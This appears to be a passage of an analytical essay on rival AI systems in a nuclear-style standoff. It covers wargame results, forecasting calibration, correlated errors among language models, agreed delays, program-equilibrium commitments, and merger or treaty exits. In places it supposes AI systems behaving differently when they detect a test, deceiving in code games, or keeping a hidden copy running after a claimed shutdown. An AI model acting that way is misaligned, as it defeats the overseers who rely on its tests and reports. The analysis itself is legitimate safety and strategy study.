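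The game's rules probably explain much of the rest. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that the opportunity might not come again, and models unsurprisingly repeated this reasoning when they explained their attacks. The models had nothing of their own to lose in a simulated nuclear war, whereas an AI system in a real standoff might lose the machines it runs on.

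Neither experiment can be used to estimate w, the chance that a crisis ends in war. In 21 games, a player deliberately chose all-out war once. Even in a fair sample of crises, that result would be compatible with true rates from about 0.1 to 24 per cent, and the games were not a fair sample because the researchers designed each scenario to put the players under pressure. The games also began with the crisis already under way, so they do not show how often crises would arise.

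The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions. Payne's results suggest that a model's restraint in open-ended games is poor evidence of how it will behave when time is running out. Tests that change only the deadline or only the accident rate could properly measure the effect of each.

The benchmark also showed that it would be hard for a rival to predict an AI system's decision, even after correctly observing what the system decided in an identical crisis. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent.

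## What could lower the risk or end the standoff peacefully

The strongest argument for a long peace between AI rivals is that they could prepare for crises in ways no government can. They could rehearse millions of crises in calm periods, replay their mistakes exactly, and perhaps prove to each other how they will behave. If this preparation cut the risk that each crisis leads to war by a larger factor than their speed increased the number of crises, they could keep the peace far longer than states do.

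### More thought and better estimates

A fast rival can do much of its thinking before a crisis starts, when no deadline is near. It could decide how to respond to thousands of possible incidents, then spend the crisis working out which of them it faces.

But the other side can prepare too. If both sides become ten times better at spotting deception and ten times better at deceiving, they may misjudge each other as often as before. Extra thought should help more with faults and natural events, which nobody designed to mislead. Solar storms, for example, don't become harder to distinguish from attacks as the systems improve, so these misreadings could become rare even between systems that are skilled at deceiving each other.

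AI systems might also lower the risk if they are better calibrated than human leaders, because a side that overestimates the chance of attack may strike first out of fear. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of forecasts, were between 0.16 and 0.18, much worse than the 0.084 of the human forecasters' combined prediction. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, which would be dangerous in a system that watches for attacks.

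Those models are several generations old and were given only each question and some background, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best current systems could forecast. A harder problem is that the most important forecasts in a standoff concern events that have never happened. Even with an excellent forecaster, checking whether a 1 in 10,000 estimate is right takes tens of thousands of similar cases.

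### Exact records of past errors

Witnesses still disagree about what happened on the submarine B-59, and historians can only guess how likely it was to attack. An AI system could record everything it received and did during a near miss, then restart itself from the same moment thousands of times with small changes. If 30 of 10,000 reruns ended in an order to attack, it would estimate the chance of an attack at 0.3 per cent. However, each side could rerun only its own part, and to include the other side accurately, the rivals would have to share their records, which would also reveal their weaknesses.

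Fixing errors also brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from tests of a command and control system whose programmers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. After 6,380 units of running time and 40 failures, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units. After 74,364 units and 130 failures, it was 1,054. Running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, which leaves many that rarely appear. Some repairs also introduce new faults.

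In these figures, the failure rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the time spent testing. By the earlier result on falling hazards, a standoff whose hazard fell that slowly would still fail eventually, although it could last much longer than one whose hazard never fell.

### Agreed delays

The rivals could agree to wait a fixed time before responding to an apparent attack. At s = 1,000, a delay of one hour gives each side about six weeks of thinking time. It also leaves time for slow checks, such as sending a drone, and for the other side to explain itself. If a software fault in one system damages the other's power station, its owner could admit the fault, hand over the evidence and offer compensation before anyone retaliates.

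Delaying a response is safe only for forces that can survive an attack, and even they may shrink while they wait. Suppose a side has a hundred hidden stores of weapons and an attacker can find and destroy 5 per cent of those remaining each hour. About 95 would be left after one hour, but only about 29 after a day. The right delay depends on how fast an attacker can search, and an attacker who knows its length can plan to finish before it ends.

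Each side would also be tempted to drop the delay in a crisis, when the delay would help most. The United States loosened its controls during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when its fighters over Alaska carried nuclear missiles. A physical delay is harder to abandon. If a side stores its weapons apart from their launchers and needs ten days to put them together, it can't use them until ten days after it decides to end the delay, and by then the crisis may be over. The rival might mistake the assembly work for preparation for an attack, so the agreement would need rules for giving notice.

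Cyberweapons are a harder case because a program needs no assembly. A rival can watch one disconnected computer but cannot easily confirm that no other copy is ready to run.

### Restraint without a binding agreement

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He calls his approach Resilient Equilibrium, and it is the reverse of MAIM, which he considers destabilising. Each side would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would hide, disperse and harden its own systems so that no first strike could succeed. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

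His proposal depends on gradual change. He expects superintelligence to arrive in a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither side faces a sudden and total disadvantage. He concedes that crossing a single, profound threshold could end the present calm. Between AI rivals, even all those small steps might take only a few weeks, too little time to build new defences. The side that had fallen behind would then find restraint hardest.

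Resilience can also reduce trust, because a side that hides its computers to protect them from attack makes it harder for its rival to check that it is keeping its promises. The rivals could reveal how many protected sites they have without revealing where they are, but neither could be sure that the other had declared them all.

### When every check makes the same mistake

A side could have several AI systems check every warning and every decision to attack. This helps much less if the systems tend to make the same mistakes, which is a form of common-mode failure.

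Engineers found long before language models existed that separately written programs can fail together. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers three programs that vote on each output. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the paper also describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never share ideas, because some inputs are harder than others and tend to make every version fail.

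Recent studies found the same pattern in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. If this continues, checkers will become less independent as they become more capable.

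Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of the three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. As an illustration, suppose two yes-or-no checks each fail one time in a hundred. If they were independent, both would fail one time in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.2, they would fail together about one time in 480, and with a correlation of 0.77, about one time in 130. At 0.77, the second check would catch less than a quarter of the errors that get past the first.

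Using different kinds of model makes them somewhat less likely to fail in the same way. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by testing how far a compression program could use patterns in one model's text to shorten another's. They then measured how much more often than chance pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. This excess was 48 per cent lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar.

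How a side combines its checkers' verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. A rule that let any one model veto an attack could make use of a correct model that the majority would outvote. But a mistaken veto could also stop a justified retaliation, and a rival would need to corrupt only one model to stop the side from attacking at all.

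Similar errors on the two sides of a standoff can lower or raise the risk of war, depending on whether one mistake is enough to start it. Suppose each rival has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging an incident. If either mistake alone would start a war, the risk is about 2 per cent when the errors are independent and 1.2 per cent when their correlation is 0.77, because the mistakes more often fall on the same incident. If war requires both rivals to be wrong, the same correlation raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.77 per cent. Similarity is most dangerous when peace depends on one side staying calm after the other has made a mistake.

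These measurements come from exam questions and forecasts, not crises, but they still make it unwise to assume that language models are independent of each other when a safeguard relies on several of them.

### Why a very low failure rate is hard to prove

Suppose two fast rivals go through 1,000 crises a year. To keep the yearly risk of war at 10 per cent, they can afford only about one failure in 10,000 crises. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is this low takes n crises without a war, where

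$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{1/10{,}000} \approx 30{,}000$$

Rivals that face 100 crises a year and can tolerate one failure in 1,000 would need about 3,000 real crises without a war to demonstrate that level of safety, which would take 30 years. Faster rivals would have to wait just as long, because they gain experience more quickly but need proportionally more of it to demonstrate the same safety per human year.

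They would also probably fail the test if they only just met the standard. With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through 30,000 crises without a war is 5 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, the rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similarly discouraging result using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no view about the failure rate would give a system that has run without failing only an even chance of running for as long again. After 1,000 crises without a war, such an observer would give the rivals a 50 per cent chance of getting through the next 1,000 without one. After 9,000, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 would be 90 per cent. Anyone much more confident than this needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

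Simulated crises could supply the numbers much faster. A hundred computers that each take a minute to simulate a crisis could run 30,000 in five hours. Butler and Finelli were generally pessimistic about measuring very high reliability by testing, but they found an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. Their target was one failure in a billion missions of ten hours each. Testing to that standard would take over a million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second, if tests run no faster than real use, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

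But someone also has to judge whether the program responded correctly. In their 2011 update, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the test itself can be trusted. A simulated rival may not behave like the real one, and an AI that recognises a simulation may behave differently in a real crisis. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulation is misleading and the true failure rate is 1 in 100. If that turns out to be so, war within the first year is almost certain. The overall risk for that year is therefore at least about 5 per cent, no matter how many simulated crises end well.

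Expensive analysis does not remove this doubt. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that intensive studies meant to show that accidents are extremely unlikely often turn out to be wrong. But he and Littlewood reject any fixed limit on how much reliability people can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system. A few lines of code that enforce a delay are much easier to test than a large model that decides whether to go to war.

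### Commitments a rival can check

Governments can promise restraint, but they cannot directly show a rival their intentions. AI systems might come closer to doing so, because one program can read another's code.

Suppose two rivals face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each chooses once whether to prepare a surprise attack. If both refrain, each gets 3, and if both prepare, each gets 1. A side that prepares alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each side does better by preparing, whatever the other does, so both prepare and get 1.

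The result changes if each side hands its decision to a program that can read the other's program. Each could submit the rule "refrain if the other program is an exact copy of this one, and otherwise prepare". Both then refrain and get 3. If one side submitted any other program, its rival would prepare, and it could get no more than 1. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the standard term "program equilibrium" for such an outcome, where neither side can do better by replacing its program after reading the other's.

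Requiring the two programs to be exact copies is fragile, because a harmless difference in one line would make both sides prepare. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes an alternative in which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will too. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, allows two different programs of this kind to find the proofs they need. Later work extended the result to programs with limited computing power.

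Results in practice have been less encouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. More recently, researchers have had language models write programs for similar games. The models learned to analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies* reports that they were sometimes deceptive as well as cooperative.

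Reading a large AI model is also much harder than reading a short program. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, an online essay, compares AIs reading each other's models to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Its author thinks researchers would first need far better ways to interpret models. Classical open-source game theory also assumes that each side receives the other's exact program, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out. A real rival could hand over one program and run another, or keep a hidden copy that is not bound by any promises.

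The rivals could avoid some of these problems by making a smaller commitment. Each could keep its main model secret and let the other inspect only the controller that releases its weapons. If the controller always waited a day before firing, its program could be short enough for both sides to read and for mathematicians to prove correct. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but warned that a proof applies to a description of a system, not the physical system. Inspectors would still have to check that the controller was the only way to fire the weapons.

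### Merger, treaty or a lasting balance

If rival AI systems merged, their rivalry would end. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared AI systems to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with information they hide from each other. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but their managers may not serve the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging could be much more attractive for AI systems, which could build a new AI to pursue the aims of both. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes this as combining their utility functions, the formulas that assign a value to each possible outcome.

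The two sides could agree on a design for a new system, build it at a site they both monitor, and transfer power stations and weapons to it in small steps. With a hundred equal steps, a side that cheated at any one of them would gain only about 1 per cent of what the other had to hand over. Both old systems would shut down at the end.

Critics doubt that AI systems will have explicit utility functions to combine. A neural network's aims may be encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can translate into a formula. The systems would also have to bargain over how much weight each side's aims get, and bargaining can fail for the reasons discussed earlier. A system that can copy itself might also leave a hidden copy running when it claims to shut down. These problems make an early merger implausible for systems like current models, but they do not rule it out for systems that understand their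 own workings much better.

A treaty requires less of the rivals, because they can keep their separate aims. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which the threat of sabotage holds several nations back until they agree to a treaty enforced by AI systems, and no nation can take over the others. The author's personal guess is that there is a 25 per cent chance that no nation will gain a decisive advantage this century and that humanity will avoid an existential catastrophe, but a treaty is only one of several routes to that result. An enforcer strong enough to stop either side from leaving the treaty would also be strong enough to rule them both, while a weaker one could only report violations.

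The rivals might also remain in balance without ever merging or signing a treaty. Supporters point out that no single power has permanently conquered Europe since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and that many species of plankton coexist while competing for the same resources. Sceptics reply that the territory of the Holy Roman Empire has gone from about 300 sovereign states in 1648 to about seven today. Neither side's example is much like a standoff between two rivals. Europe's powers could form alliances against the strongest, which two lone rivals cannot do. They also fought many wars while the balance lasted, so a balance of power can survive for centuries without keeping the peace.

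France and Germany are a more hopeful precedent. They fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and war between them is now almost unimaginable, even though they remain separate states. Rivals can apparently stop being dangerous to each other without merging, but France and Germany needed decades of trade, shared institutions and protection by a stronger ally. AI rivals could negotiate much faster, but they might have no stronger ally to protect them both.

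### Whether war or peace comes first

A possible peaceful exit changes the arithmetic of a standoff, because war and exit then compete, and whichever comes first ends the standoff.

Let h be the yearly rate of war and e the yearly rate of peaceful exit, both constant. The chance that neither has happened by time t is exp(−(h + e)t) . The chance that war comes first is the chance of war at each moment, given that the standoff has lasted until then, added up over all time:

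$$\int_0^\infty h\,\exp(-(h+e)t)\,dt = \frac{h}{h+e}$$

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. The table starts with a 1 per cent rate of war and a 5 per cent rate of exit, then multiplies one or both by ten.

| What becomes ten times faster | War rate | Exit rate | War comes first | Median time until either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 5% | 17% | 12 years |
| Both | 10% | 50% | 17% | 14 months |
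| Only war | 10% | 5% | 67% | 5 years |
| Only exit | 1% | 50% | 2% | 16 months |

If faster thinking speeds up the paths to war and to peace equally, the chance of a peaceful ending stays the same and the outcome only comes sooner. The most dangerous case is when war can happen entirely through software, but peace requires inspectors, new buildings or the approval of human governments. Speed could instead help peace more than war, for example if most of the work of reaching a treaty is negotiation and most causes of war are physical.

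The formula understates the risk of war if a peaceful exit takes some minimum time. Suppose that no exit is possible for the first two years, because the rivals have to build a joint site or install monitoring equipment. At the original rates, the chance that war comes first rises only from 17 to 18 per cent. For fast rivals, with both rates ten times higher but the same two-year delay, it rises from 17 to 32 per cent.

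Agreements can also collapse. If half of them do and the rivals return to the same standoff, the effective exit rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent a year, and the chance that war comes first rises from 17 to 29 per cent. A failed merger could do more damage, because each side would have learned where the other keeps its weapons.
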